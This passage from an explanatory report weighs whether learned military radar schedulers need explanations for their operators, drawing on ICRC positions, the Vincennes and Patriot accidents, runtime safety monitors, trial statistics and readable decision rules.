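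| Military Standard 882E (US) | Binding when a directive or contract invokes it | No group named | No | Hazard analysis, with software analysis and testing graded by criticality |
| NATO principles | Political commitment | Not specified | No | Review, verification and validation |
| EASA guidance (civil) | Advisory for military projects | Developers, certifiers, investigators and users, according to need | Only where users or investigators need it | Assurance of the learning process, recorded data, explanations suited to each group |

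## The case that operators and commanders need reasons

Under the rules described so far, a team could field a learned scheduler without giving the radar crew reasons for the scheduler's decisions. Critics argue that if a crew must answer for what a system does, it has to understand the system well enough to step in at the right moment. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the law of armed conflict, takes this view of autonomous weapons and of software that informs attacks. Researchers who study how soldiers work with automation reached a similar view by studying accidents, and some armed forces have themselves asked for explainable systems.

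### From responsibility to reasons

A radar operator produces a picture that other people act on. For *Artificial Intelligence to Improve Situation Awareness for AEW&C Operators*, Bung Tidblom and Jansson (2021) worked with the manufacturer Saab to study the crews of airborne early-warning aircraft. On these aircraft, a surveillance operator manages the sensors and, on some missions, identifies targets. The crew uses the resulting picture of air and sea traffic to guide fighters and report anything unusual.

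If the picture leads to an attack, people are legally responsible for it. The ICRC's *Submission to the United Nations Secretary-General on Artificial Intelligence*, from April 2025, states that the humans using a system, not the system itself, must comply with the law. Whoever plans, decides on or carries out an attack must judge whether it is lawful and remains accountable for that judgement.

An operator can intervene, for example by ordering the radar to search a sector, stay on one target or return to a fixed timetable. These controls are useful only to someone who knows when to use them. An override button provides a means of taking back control, but the ICRC's *Autonomy, artificial intelligence and robotics* also lists awareness of the situation and enough time among a human supervisor's needs.

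Suppose the operator of the five-target radar has seen no new aircraft for several minutes and is considering doubling the search time. If tracking takes 2.25 seconds of the 2.5-second cycle, doubling search from 0.25 to 0.5 seconds cuts tracking time by 11 per cent and enlarges the searched area by about 41 per cent, which seems worthwhile. But if search already takes half the cycle, doubling it leaves no time for tracking.

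Those figures show what an override would sacrifice, but whether it is wise depends on why the tracks are taking so much time. Two distant aircraft may need long looks, in which case the operator should probably leave the radar alone. Or one target may be flying through interference and using radar time with little benefit, in which case dropping it would be better than shortening every track. The same dwell times can call for different actions, so an operator who sees only the dwell times has to guess. After a few bad guesses, the operator may well stop intervening and would then be only nominally responsible for the radar picture.

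Hawley (2017), in *Patriot Wars*, supports much of this from experience. Hawley is an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory who has worked with the Patriot air-defence system for more than 35 years, and considers an automated system with a poorly trained crew to be fully automatic in practice. To intervene well, operators need to understand how the control algorithms determine what the system does. However, Hawley's main remedy is longer training on hard cases, with trust that grows through experience. This requires crews to understand the system in advance, which they could do without on-screen explanations.

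Military customers want explanations for several purposes. *Managing Expectations* (Mohan, 2022) reports that the Swedish Defence Research Agency began work in 2020 on explanations that would help users form a mental model of a system, specialists learn from its tactics, developers find faults before deployment, and forces obey the rules of war. The Indian Navy called for papers on explainable AI at sea the same year, reasoning that senior officers would be reluctant to adopt systems whose recommendations they did not trust. But an explanation that makes officers trust a system is useful only if the system deserves that trust, and in 2003 Patriot crews trusted their system too much.

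### How far the Red Cross position reaches

The ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026) has the firmest wording. If a weapon's design prevents its user from understanding, predicting or explaining its output, the ICRC considers its use "tantamount to blind firing" and therefore unlawful. The ICRC reasons that such a user cannot direct the weapon at a specific military objective or limit its effects, as the law requires.

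The ICRC's analysis covers weapons that select and strike targets without human intervention after someone activates them. It expressly excludes systems that are autonomous only in other functions, so it does not cover a radar scheduler. The ICRC's *Artificial intelligence and machine learning in armed conflict* gives surveillance as an example of a use of AI that does not by itself make a military robot an autonomous weapon. Applying the line about blind firing to every learned radar would therefore take it well beyond its scope.

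In its submission to the UN, the ICRC says a weapon's user must understand, among other things, the nature and functioning of its sensors and the risk of error. This indirectly covers some radars, because radar is one of the sensors of an air-defence battery that fires automatically. If a learned scheduler can leave a track so out of date that the battery fires at the wrong aircraft, the commander who switches on automatic mode arguably has to know when that can happen.

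For software that only informs human decisions, the ICRC makes a longer and milder set of preliminary recommendations. It says users should be able to challenge an output, understand the causal link between inputs and outputs, and know how current the underlying data are, which for a radar means how recently each track was updated. The recommendations are aimed at tools that combine data into analyses and recommendations, so a scheduler fits only loosely. But the ICRC also warns that when several systems contribute to one decision, an error in one can spread to the others, and a scheduler is near the start of that chain.

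Even for weapons, the legal argument does not fully establish a need for explanations. The ICRC sometimes writes "understand, predict or explain" and sometimes "understand, predict and explain", a difference that affects whether explanation is required. Its underlying concern is control over a weapon's effects, so it asks that users be able to predict those effects with reasonable certainty. Thorough testing might make a network predictable enough for that even if nobody could explain its individual decisions. The ICRC maintains that existing law already forbids weapons that nobody can understand or predict, but it also wants a treaty that explicitly forbids them. JURIST's *Autonomous weapons prompt renewed push for binding global rules* (2026) reported that the ICRC's president and the UN Secretary-General repeated the call for binding rules in August 2026.

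### What misread automation has cost

On 3 July 1988 the US cruiser Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats in the Persian Gulf when an airliner, Iran Air Flight 655, took off from an airfield that civil and military aircraft shared. The crew mistook it for an F-14 fighter and shot it down, killing 290 people, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Pentagon Admits Error in Downing Iranian Jet, Clears Captain, Crew*. In the US Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988), Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, endorsed the inquiry and concluded that the ship's Aegis combat system had worked as designed and that its sensor data were accurate.

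The crew nevertheless got two things wrong. An operator using equipment that requests identity codes from aircraft picked up a code that the ship's intelligence linked to Iranian F-14s, but the airliner was not sending that code. The equipment checked for replies at a range the operator had set near the airfield, and this range did not follow the selected aircraft unless someone adjusted it by hand, so the code may have come from another aircraft. Then, as the airliner climbed, a crew member reported that it was descending. Twenty to 30 seconds after the first such report, the captain decided to fire.

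Crowe doubted that either mistake decided the outcome, because the contact was closing, it had not answered warnings, and the captain had less than five minutes. Crowe was the country's most senior officer judging an American crew, so a reader may discount his view somewhat. He still recommended examining a display that would show whether a contact was ascending or descending, and doing more work on the design of Aegis displays generally.

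On the night of 22 March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, a US Patriot battery in Kuwait shot down a Royal Air Force Tornado returning to base, killing both crew. According to the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), the battery's screen showed the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars, coming straight at the battery. The Tornado did not answer the identity check because its equipment had a fault its crew didn't know about. The battery's crew had about a minute to decide, and fired in self-defence.

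The British board of inquiry attributed the wrong symbol to the classification criteria in Patriot's computer. The criteria were based on the many anti-radiation missiles in use worldwide, not just those Iraq was known to have, and were so broad that a Tornado descending to land met them. The crew had learned to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. The board thought Patriot would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed if the crew had waited. The battery also lacked some of its communications equipment and one set of identity codes.

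According to Hawley, the second loss followed from an attempt to prevent another. Units began keeping their launchers on standby so that Patriot could stay in automatic mode without firing. Electromagnetic interference then produced a false track of a ballistic missile. The tactical director at battalion headquarters ordered the batteries to bring their launchers to ready, intending only to prepare. Because the batteries were in automatic mode, the first available launcher fired. There was no ballistic missile to intercept, and the interceptor shot down a US Navy F-18. By Hawley's count, these losses made up two of eleven engagements.

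Reviewers disagreed about the main fault. SpaceNews reported that the Defense Science Board, a Pentagon advisory panel, found that Patriot had too much autonomy and that its operators should have had a larger role in choosing targets. *Not by widgets alone*, in Armed Forces Journal, reports that an Army Research Laboratory team blamed designers for automating functions without considering the effect on human performance, and crews for relying too much on the automation. *Machine Failing* (2024) uses the Vincennes and Patriot cases to argue that flawed acquisition and software development contribute to such accidents.

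### How far the lesson carries over

Aegis and Patriot both used rules written by people, not learned policies, and neither accident arose from how a radar allocated its time. The incidents are evidence about how people supervise automation under pressure, but they provide no direct evidence about neural networks.

These cases also support a narrower demand than reasons for decisions, which is a clear display of the system's state. The Vincennes crew would have benefited from an arrow showing that the airliner was climbing and a mark showing where the identity equipment was listening. The tactical director in the F-18 case needed a clear reminder that the batteries were in automatic mode. A designer can display all of this information without explaining any algorithm.

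The system had a reason for its classification in the Tornado case, but showing it to the crew might have made matters worse. A screen listing the grounds would have shown that the object was heading towards them, matched the flight profile of an anti-radiation missile and had not answered the identity check. Every item would have been true, and a crew trained to trust the system would probably have fired with more confidence. The crew did not know that the criteria were loose enough to fit a landing aircraft. Because that is true of the rule in general, it is best taught in training, before a crew has only a minute to decide.

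Training and doctrine may matter more than anything the display shows. CSET's *AI Safety and Automation Bias* compares the Army's use of Patriot with the Navy's use of Aegis and concludes that organisations can use the same tools in very different ways. In a briefing after the war, the Army admitted that twelve years of concentrating on ballistic missiles had weakened some of the operators' skills in tracking other air traffic (Government Executive, *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems*, 2003).

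In one respect, though, the case for explanation is stronger for a learned system. The British board could criticise Patriot's criteria because somebody had written them down and could say where they came from. If a network had learned to classify missiles from examples, the board would have had the Tornado's flight path and the network's classification, but no written criteria to examine. An inquiry into a learned scheduler would have the same problem.

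### What an operator would ask

Some operator questions take more knowledge of the network to answer than others. Sheh and Monteath (2026), in *Defining Explainable AI for Requirements Analysis*, distinguish between explanations that name the inputs that mattered, describe how the model used them, or explain how training produced the model. They also distinguish between justifying one decision and teaching a person how the system behaves in general, including how much an input would have to change to alter the decision. The table applies these distinctions to a radar.

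| Question | Useful answer | Kind of explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Is that sector empty, or has the radar hardly searched it? | Recent search time in the sector and the chance of detecting an aircraft there | None; a record of what the radar did |
| Why is this track stale? | Time since the last good look, what received the time instead, and which inputs led to that | How the policy used its inputs in particular decisions |
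| What would make the radar look there? | The smallest realistic change that would alter the allocation | Where the policy's decisions change |
| Has it dealt with a situation like this before? | Similar cases from training or trials, with the results | Comparison with other cases |
| Why does it favour distant targets at all? | The reward, the value placed on search, and the training scenarios | How training produced the policy |

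Operators may ask the first question most often, and answering it requires no explanation of the policy. Lu and colleagues' network can give search too few resources overall, but it cannot neglect the north in particular. A policy that points the beam itself, like those Ewers and colleagues trained for a fighter's radar, could neglect the north.

A program could answer the third question for the five-target radar by feeding the trained network the current sixteen inputs again and raising the tracking cost of Target 2 step by step until Target 2 gets a longer look than Target 3. The answer might be that the radar will switch once its uncertainty about Target 2 has doubled. Because the program tests the network itself, the answer doesn't depend on a simplified copy. However, it assumes that the other fifteen inputs stay the same, and they won't when the targets are moving.

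### Different people need different accounts

Before a mission, a commander decides whether to turn on the learned scheduler, how much search matters, and whether weapons may fire automatically on the radar's tracks. Marijan (2025), in *Through a Glass, Darkly*, asks whether a commander has to understand how every node of an AI system is connected. For a scheduler, that is surely unnecessary, but the commander does need to know in which conditions the radar finds aircraft late and whether an enemy could make it look elsewhere. According to Hawley's account of the F-18, the commander must also know how the modes of the radar and the launchers combine.

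A maintainer has to tell a hardware fault from the effect of the network's decision. If Target 2's track is poor, the network may have given it little time, or the transmitter may be losing power while the network allocates time normally. The maintainer can tell which by comparing the dwell times in the log with the strength of the returning echoes, and needs to have the network's policy examined only in the first case.

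Investigators make the strictest demands because they want the actual cause, and a plausible story could mislead them. Sheh and Monteath distinguish explanations drawn from the decision process itself from those that another method constructs by observing it, and they ask for the first kind in forensic and compliance work. For ordinary users, such as someone puzzled by a service robot, they accept putting believability ahead of truth, provided the explanation matches what the robot does in situations people are likely to see. Radar operators should not count as ordinary users. An operator who overrides the radar because of an explanation is using that explanation to predict how a critical system will behave, and Sheh and Monteath consider it vital in that case to know which kind of explanation one has.

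Legal reviewers assess a system before it enters service and again after it changes. The ICRC wants these reviews to cover decision-support software that forms part of a weapon or of the process for using one, and to consider how users behave as well as how the software works. For a radar, a reviewer would examine how often it confuses or loses tracks, in what conditions, and whether crews notice. Reasons for a single dwell would add little to this review.

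### The objection of speed

At an ordinary reading speed of 240 words a minute, an operator reads ten words in one 2.5-second cycle, so even a one-sentence reason for an allocation would be out of date before the operator finished reading it. Hawley accepts a version of this objection for firing decisions, because ballistic missile engagements are too complex and too quick for people to take part in directly, and operators who supervise too closely can be overwhelmed in a mass attack. Long quiet periods cause a different problem. The general who asked for the Patriot study described the job as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic".

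The objection rules out having people approve each allocation. It weakens the argument from responsibility less, because operators answer for decisions that are slower than the radar's. The minute that the Patriot crew had is long enough for 24 allocations, and the Vincennes captain had nearly five minutes. The ICRC recommends what soldiers call tactical patience, which means deliberately slowing down at certain points to leave time for thought. Although a radar cannot pause its scheduling, a crew can sometimes wait before firing, and waiting would probably have saved the Tornado.

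Explanations on this slower scale would describe patterns. After a mission, a crew could review the periods when search fell short and learn what tends to cause them. This would resemble the training on hard cases that Hawley recommends and the after-action reviews that the ICRC wants. During the mission, the radar could show a message only when something unusual had lasted long enough to matter. Even then the message has to be short, since Mohan notes that in a US research programme on explainable AI, the effort of interpreting explanations could hinder users' performance.

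The operator must also be able to act on the message. Hawley's chief complaint about Patriot's automatic mode is that it was nearly all or nothing and gave crews few points at which to influence the engagement logic. In Lu and colleagues' radar, designers fix the value placed on search before training. A crew would need controls that work over minutes, such as a minimum share for search or an instruction to drop a target.

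With such controls, an alert might read, "Search below 12 per cent for two minutes because uncertainty about Targets 1 and 4 keeps rising." The first part is a sum from the log that anyone can check. The part after "because" is a claim about why the network made that choice, and an operator who drops Targets 1 and 4 for that reason is relying on the claim being true.

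## The case for relying on tested and bounded behaviour

Some people would design the whole radar so that nobody has to rely on explanations of the network's decisions. They would test the learned scheduler to find out how it behaves, train crews to expect that behaviour, and add hard limits that hold whatever the network proposes. An alert might then read only "Search below 12 per cent for two minutes", which gives no reasons that could be false. British defence policy tends towards this approach in putting performance ahead of explaining single decisions, as does the Military Aviation Authority in recommending safety monitors.

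### Predictability in place of reasons

The philosopher Nathan Gabriel Wood makes the fullest military case for this view in *Explainable AI in the military domain* (2024). Wood argues that explanations help the people who build and repair a system much more than the people who take it into combat, but does not oppose explainable AI.

Wood begins with autonomous weapons that contain no AI. Some missiles home on radar emissions, and the close-in guns that defend ships against missiles assess threats mainly by speed and heading. Armed forces have used such weapons for decades. They contain no opaque model to explain, and a soldier needs to know only when they will work and when they won't, which training can teach. These weapons show that a system can be autonomous without being opaque, but that gives little support for relying on a radar scheduler that is a neural network. The example also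 makes hand-written rules sound safer than they have been. Patriot misclassified a Tornado aircraft using hand-written criteria.

Whether an opaque system is predictable depends partly on what "predictable" means. According to a post on the ICRC's law and policy blog, the black-box problem makes fully autonomous technology inherently unpredictable. Wood considers a drone that maps a network of tunnels. Nobody can say exactly what the drone will do, because nobody knows what is in the tunnels, but the same is true of soldiers sent on that mission. For Wood, the useful question is whether people can say what the system will do in a given situation. The trained scheduler does rather well by this standard, because it is a fixed function and an engineer can find out what it would do in any state by running it. A crew can't do that in their heads, so they would depend on patterns that engineers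 had found by testing, such as a tendency to search less when several tracks are distant.

Wood then asks when anyone would use an explanation. If a system operates without supervision, nobody is there to read one. A list made beforehand of everything that might affect its decisions would be too long to use, and a shortened list might omit the item that mattered. If a person supervises the system, a brief explanation may leave out the cause of a mistake, while a full one takes time and may require an engineer's training. Explanations can also mislead. Wood borrows an example from the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin, in which heat maps show the parts of a dog photograph that an image classifier relied on. The map of evidence for "Siberian husky" would probably have reassured anyone who saw it alone, but it looked much like the map for "transverse flute".

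### Handlers, dogs and misplaced confidence

Wood's model for the alternative is a combat assault dog and its handler. Nobody can know the dog's reasons, and it sometimes does something new and unwanted. But a handler who has trained with it for a long time can predict its behaviour well and knows the situations in which it tends to misbehave. An animal psychologist may better understand why dogs act as they do but be worse at predicting this one. Wood makes the same point with a pet, Buddy, whose six kinds of sniffing call for different responses. Wood could tell a stranger that Buddy sniffs faster when food is nearby, but the stranger would not know how fast Buddy normally sniffs. For opaque military AI, Wood wants dedicated handlers, each responsible for one system or a small linked group, who work with it from training to deployment. In *Reliability Standards for Autonomous Weapons* (2024),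 Wood similarly objects to critics who judge only the machine's reliability.

The network is in one way easier to get to know than a dog, because it always gives the same output for the same input. But a handler can watch a dog, while a radar crew could work with the scheduler for a year without learning how it behaves, unless the display showed how much time each task received. Dogs also change slowly, whereas engineers can retrain a network and replace the old version overnight, leaving the crew familiar with a policy that is no longer in use. A navy that took Wood's advice would have to limit how often it changed the network and retrain its crews each time.

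Wood thinks explanations could weaken this familiarity by inviting misplaced confidence. Commanders may assume that someone trained on one explainable system can run another, or that anyone who reads the explanations carefully can supervise the system without long experience of it. Suppose an operator moves to a ship whose radar has the same display but a network trained for different waters. One-line explanations in the familiar wording would make the two radars seem alike and might never show how they differ. Wood also fears that explainability will become an "ethical check box" that lets a force deploy a system nobody can handle. Wood offers no experiment to support these predictions about how organisations will behave.

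Wood does want explanations in the laboratory, where they speed up training and fault-finding. *Targeting in the Black Box* (2024), from the US Military Academy's Lieber Institute, calls for explainability to regain priority in military AI. For a radar, the two views could be closer than they sound, because Wood would not object to an engineer asking why the network had missed a target.

### Which decisions call for reasons

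Philosophers have developed the general form of this argument mainly in writing about medicine. Doctors prescribed aspirin for most of a century before anyone knew how it worked, because experience showed that it relieved pain. They argue that if evidence of success is enough for a drug, it should be enough for an algorithm, and that a hospital that prefers a less accurate algorithm because it is explainable will harm some of its patients.

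Robbins (2019) argues in *A Misdirected Principle with a Catch* that the need for reasons depends on the decision, not on who or what makes it. A parent expects a child to explain why she hit her brother but not why she started dancing, because only the first did any harm. Robbins would ask for reasons wherever a decision can do serious harm and judge other uses by results. For example, software that listens to emergency calls for signs of cardiac arrest was 93 per cent accurate, against 73 per cent for human operators, and about 30 seconds faster. Robbins sees no point in withholding it for lack of an explanation.

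This argument only partly supports the learned radar. Robbins includes weapons targeting among the decisions that need reasons, and recommends hand-coded rules for all such decisions. Setting a dwell time is not a targeting decision, but if the radar fails to look at an aircraft, there may be nobody else looking, whereas a human operator is still listening to the emergency caller when the software misses a cardiac arrest.

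Robbins also argues that a person can judge an explanation only if they already know which considerations are acceptable, and that someone who knows this could write those considerations into ordinary code instead of using machine learning. This argument is weaker for a radar than for Robbins's example of a bank loan, because an engineer may be sure that distance and uncertainty are proper considerations without knowing how to weigh five targets against search. The same engineer would immediately recognise an improper consideration, such as a target's position in the network's input. The five targets occupy numbered slots and the numbering is arbitrary, so a network that favoured whichever target was in slot 1 would be faulty. A tester can check for this without any explanation by swapping two targets between slots and seeing whether their dwell times swap as well.

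Buijsman (2026) replies to the medical argument in *Accuracy is not all you need!* that an accurate system does not guarantee accurate decisions by the people who use it. In one experiment that Buijsman cites, people working alone judged correctly 55.5 per cent of the time whether a hotel review was deceptive. With advice from software that was right 86 per cent of the time, they were right only 53.9 per cent of the time, because they usually kept to their own answer when the software disagreed. In another, professional recruiters did worse and put in less effort with software that was 85 per cent accurate than with software that was 75 per cent accurate. A scheduler avoids part of this problem because nobody approves its allocations one by one. The recruiter result is more worrying for Wood's handlers, because a crew whose radar nearly always divides its time well may stop watching for mistakes.

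Buijsman accepts that opaque software can contribute indirectly to a decision, as long as people can explain the final decision. For example, one sepsis system suggests which tests to run, and the doctor makes the diagnosis from the results. A radar scheduler is similar because it also chooses where to gather evidence. A crew could justify firing by citing a track and a failed identity check, without mentioning the network that scheduled the radar. The comparison is weaker when evidence is missing, because a doctor can order a test that the software left out, but a crew cannot ask about an aircraft that never appeared on the screen.

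### A runtime monitor for the five-target radar

Hard limits deal with some of these omissions. A runtime monitor for the five-target radar could enforce at least 0.25 seconds of search in every 2.5-second cycle and at most ten seconds, or four cycles, between looks at any confirmed track. The system that Lu and colleagues describe has neither limit. A penalty discourages heavy tracking, but nothing stops the network from giving a target no time for several minutes.

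The monitor would sit between the network and the antenna and keep a counter for each track. Its designers would have to define a look, say as 0.2 seconds of dwell time. In each cycle, the monitor would reserve 0.2 seconds for every track that was due. It would then scale down whatever else the network had proposed if the total would exceed 2.25 seconds, and leave the remaining time for search.

Suppose the network proposes 1.5, 0.9, 0, 0.3 and 0.1 seconds for the five targets. These total 2.8 seconds, which is longer than the cycle, and Target 3 is due for a look. The monitor sets aside 0.2 seconds for Target 3, which leaves 2.05 seconds for the other four, and multiplies each of their proposals by 2.05/2.8, or about 0.73. Targets 1, 2, 4 and 5 receive 1.10, 0.66, 0.22 and 0.07 seconds. Because 0.07 seconds is too short to count as a look, the counter for Target 5 keeps running.

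Simple arithmetic proves that both limits hold whatever the network outputs. Even if all five tracks fall due together, their looks take one second, well within the 2.25 seconds available. The proof assumes that the monitor's code is correct, that its clock works and that the antenna carries out the monitor's commands, but engineers can check all of these by traditional methods.

However, the guarantee covers time, not measurement quality. At 10 km, an accurate measurement may take 1.6 seconds, so a 0.2-second look gives only an eighth of the signal-to-noise ratio needed. Engineers could not simply guarantee 1.6-second looks instead, because only one fits into each cycle's tracking time. With five targets at 10 km, the radar could measure only four of them in four cycles, and somebody would have to decide which track to drop.

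The ten-second limit also needs a justification, and it can be justified from physics without any knowledge of the network. The error in a target's predicted position is about 12.5 metres along each axis after one cycle, but errors in speed carry forward, so it grows to about 74 metres after three cycles and 115 metres after four. At 10 km, a beam one degree wide covers about 87 metres either side of its centre. The target could easily be outside the beam after four cycles, so a careful engineer would probably choose a limit of three.

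Overrides also alter the network's next inputs, so a network trained without the monitor may meet states that never arose in training. Engineers should therefore test the network and monitor together, and preferably train them together. A count of overrides would then be a useful warning in service. If the monitor has to correct the network every other cycle, conditions have probably changed since training, and the radar is relying largely on the monitor's crude rule.

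Commanders can set further limits before a mission. Wood (2026) argues that such limits give people meaningful control even over a weapon that nobody supervises after launch. For example, an anti-tank weapon may be able to tell tanks from cars but not from heavy farm machinery. Its users can keep it away from farmland, or use it there only at night. For the radar, a commander might allow the learned scheduler only when there are five or fewer tracks and no known jamming, and return to a fixed timetable otherwise. Software can easily count the tracks, but a crew may not notice a new kind of interference until it has damaged the tracks.

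### What 3,000 clean trials show

No monitor can ensure that the network divides the remaining time well, so the rest of the case depends on trials. Suppose each trial is a ten-minute scenario in which one new aircraft appears, and the radar fails if it takes more than 30 seconds to start a track. A team runs 3,000 independent trials and sees no failures. If the true failure rate were 0.1 per cent, the chance of seeing no failures would be 0.999 to the power of 3,000, or about 5 per cent, and any higher rate would make it less likely. The team can therefore say with 95 per cent confidence that the rate is no higher than about 0.1 per cent. As a rule of thumb, the bound at this confidence level is three divided by the number of trials, provided none fail.

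A failure rate of 0.1 per cent may still be too high. If 200 radars each met one new aircraft a day, it would mean a failure every five days on average. To show a rate of one in a million, the team would need about three million trials without a failure, or 57 years of radar time. A simulator can run the trials faster, but the result then depends on how accurate the simulator is. A single failure raises the number of trials needed for the 0.1 per cent bound from 3,000 to about 4,740. If engineers respond to the failure by retraining, they have a new network and must, strictly speaking, start the trials again.

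Consecutive time slots in a radar test are also not independent trials, because they contain the same targets in almost the same places. Lu and colleagues compared their methods over 50,000 time slots, nearly 35 hours of radar time. In their simulation, a new target could appear only once every 100 slots, with a probability of 3 per cent, so a run of that length would contain about 15 new targets. Fifteen trials without a failure would show only that the failure rate is below about 18 per cent. Lu and colleagues were measuring average performance and made no claim about failure rates, but a similar run from a supplier would be very weak evidence of safety.

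### Enemies, rare cases and the choice of limits

These bounds apply only to conditions like those in the trials, and in war the enemy helps to choose the conditions. Suppose the scheduler fails in one situation in 10,000, perhaps when two aircraft cross while a third flies through interference. It would still have a 74 per cent chance of completing 3,000 random trials without a failure. The fault would hardly matter in peacetime, but an enemy who discovered it could create that situation on purpose, and the radar might then fail nearly every time. The comparison with aspirin does not cover this risk, because no opponent is looking for conditions in which the drug fails.

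People who favour testing would answer that testers can supplement random trials by playing the enemy and deliberately searching for bad cases, as the US directive on autonomous weapons already calls for. The monitor's limits also hold against an enemy, because they depend only on the allocation, not its cause. A decoy might draw radar time away from search, but it could not push search below 0.25 seconds. This protection is real but limited, because search at that level covers half the area that it covers with a full second.

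Rare cases would be a problem even without an enemy. If testers divided each of the network's sixteen inputs into ten levels, they would have ten thousand trillion combinations to test, which would take more than 300 years at a million tests a second. The Military Aviation Authority accepts that testing will miss some anomalous behaviour and asks designers to plan for it. Explanations of what drives the network could be useful during testing because they could help testers decide where to look. Buijsman similarly argues that explanations help in correcting mistakes, but grants that patterns in the outputs are sometimes enough. When Tesla's driving software mistook the full moon for an orange traffic light, the moon's shape and colour explained the error. Buijsman also admits that even when engineers know the cause of a fault, they can often do little except retrain.

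The choice of limits is harder to defend, because a monitor prevents only the failures that somebody thought to forbid. The scheduler could stay within both limits and still give two crossing aircraft such short looks that the radar swapped their labels. A third limit could require longer looks whenever two tracks come close together, but an engineer would first have to foresee the danger. Engineers usually look for such dangers by starting from the harm and working backwards. Firing at the wrong aircraft can result from a swapped label, which can result from short looks, whatever kind of scheduler ordered them. This method works well for dangers that engineers know from other radars, but it is much less likely to uncover a fault peculiar to one network, such as neglecting slot 5 when the penalty weight is high.

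More limits would catch more of these faults, but each one takes decisions away from the network, and with enough of them the radar would hardly need a network. A better answer, which Wood's position allows, is for engineers to use explanations to find out how a system goes wrong. The crew could then rely on training and limits, provided someone on the design team understood the policy well enough to set those limits, which would be much easier if the policy were short enough to read.

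## The case for decision rules that people can read

Some researchers think nobody should use an unreadable policy for an important decision. Rudin (2018) makes the fullest case for this in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*. Rudin wants models that people can read directly, because such a model is its own explanation. A separate explanation of a neural network has to be wrong somewhere, because if it matched the network everywhere, engineers could discard the network and run the explanation instead.

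### The supposed trade-off with accuracy

Rudin argues that a readable model need not perform worse than an unreadable one, at least where the data are structured and the inputs have natural meanings. This undermines the usual reason for accepting an unreadable model, which is that people expect it to perform better. When Rudin worked on predicting failures in New York's electricity grid, changing the algorithm altered performance by at most 1 per cent. Reading the models helped more, because it exposed faults in the data and false assumptions about them.

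Rudin's other main example is COMPAS, a commercial score that American courts use to estimate whether a person will be arrested again. It uses more than 130 factors, and its formula is secret. An algorithm called CORELS produced three if-then rules that use only age, sex and past offences and were about as accurate as COMPAS on data from Broward County, Florida.

Finding short rules like these is computationally hard, and experts in each field have to decide what counts as readable there. One method scores each candidate model by its error rate plus a penalty for every rule. If the penalty is 0.01, the algorithm adds a rule only when that cuts the error rate by at least one percentage point. Rudin thinks the effort is worthwhile when mistakes are serious. According to *The Secrets of Machine Learning* (2019), most people who use machine learning never try to build a readable model, so the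 lack of one in a field is weak evidence that such a model would perform badly there.

Rudin's argument seems to fit the five-target radar, since engineers can interpret all sixteen of its inputs. But Rudin's evidence comes mostly from single predictions. Readable rules still need testing on radars, because a scheduler makes a chain of decisions in which each allocation affects the next set of inputs.

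### Rules and objectives that engineers write

Engineers had readable methods for dividing a radar's time long before anyone trained a neural network to do it. Most of these methods start by ranking the tasks. Miranda, Baker and colleagues (2006), in *Knowledge-based resource management for multifunction radar*, compared two scheduling methods and concluded that the ranking had a dominant effect on performance. If that holds generally, a crew that understands the ranking understands most of what determines how well the radar performs.

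A ranking with hard thresholds can jump when a target crosses one, as the target weights do at 10 km in one of Lu and colleagues' experiments. Fuzzy logic avoids such jumps by letting a statement be partly true. A target at 10 km might count as half "near" and half "far" and receive a priority in between. The rules can still be written in ordinary words, such as "if a target is near and approaching quickly, its priority is high". *Fuzzy logic approach for prioritisation of radar tasks and sectors of surveillance* (Miranda, Baker and colleagues, 2007) applies this method to both tasks and search sectors. When several rules overlap, a person needs a calculator to get the exact priority, but can still tell whether it will rise or fall.

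Another approach is to write down what the radar should achieve and let a program work out the allocation. The best-known version is Q-RAM, the quality-of-service resource allocation model. *Quality of service based radar resource management using deep reinforcement learning* (Durst and Brüggenwirth, 2020) describes how it works. Each task has a list of possible settings. In the paper's simulation, each target has 90 settings, from combining six dwell lengths, five transmission times and three power levels. Engineers write formulas for the resources each setting uses, the quality it gives (for example, the expected tracking error) and the value of that quality. The program drops settings that give little value for the resources they use and starts every task on a basic setting. It then repeatedly upgrades whichever task gains the most value per unit of resource, until the resources run out.

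In an invented example, raising Target 1's dwell time from 0.3 to 0.5 seconds adds 10 points of value, and raising Target 2's from 0.1 to 0.3 seconds adds 6. Both increases take 0.2 seconds, so Target 1 gets the time. That comparison is the actual reason for the decision, and an engineer can see that Target 2 would have needed a gain of more than 10 points. *Quality of service based radar resource management for interference mitigation* (2022) gives "easier, interpretable user control" as a benefit of stating quality separately for each type of task.

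Q-RAM is less predictable than its individual steps suggest. In a test with four targets, Durst and Brüggenwirth found that it did worse with 72 settings per target than with a subset of 40, even though the larger set made a better result possible. Newer versions are even harder to follow. *A resource management approach for concurrent operation of RF functionalities* (2025) adds a tree search that evaluates thousands of configurations for an antenna that can split into parts. It also provides a blueprint for writing realistic quality and value formulas. *QoS based resource management for concurrent operation using MCTS* (2025) also extends Q-RAM to systems that do several tasks at once. People can read the objective of such a program and check its answer, but no operator could predict the answer.

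### An invented rule that an operator can foresee

An invented example shows what a fully readable policy would offer a crew. The radar has three targets and always spends 2.25 seconds of each cycle on tracking. It shares that time in proportion to each target's last tracking error:

dwell time = 2.25 × (target's error ÷ sum of all errors)

If the errors are 4, 2 and 2, they add up to 8. Target 1 gets half the time, or 1.125 seconds, and the others get 0.5625 seconds each. If Target 1's error doubles to 8, the sum is 12, and the dwell times become 1.5, 0.375 and 0.375 seconds.

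| | Target 1 | Target 2 | Target 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Errors at first | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| Dwell times (s) | 1.125 | 0.5625 | 0.5625 |
| Errors after the change | 8 | 2 | 2 |
| Dwell times (s) | 1.5 | 0.375 | 0.375 |

An operator who has learned this rule can predict that Target 1 will get a longer look, though less than twice as long, and that the other two will each lose a third of their time. The operator can also tell that search will keep its 0.25 seconds, because the targets' shares always add up to 2.25 seconds.

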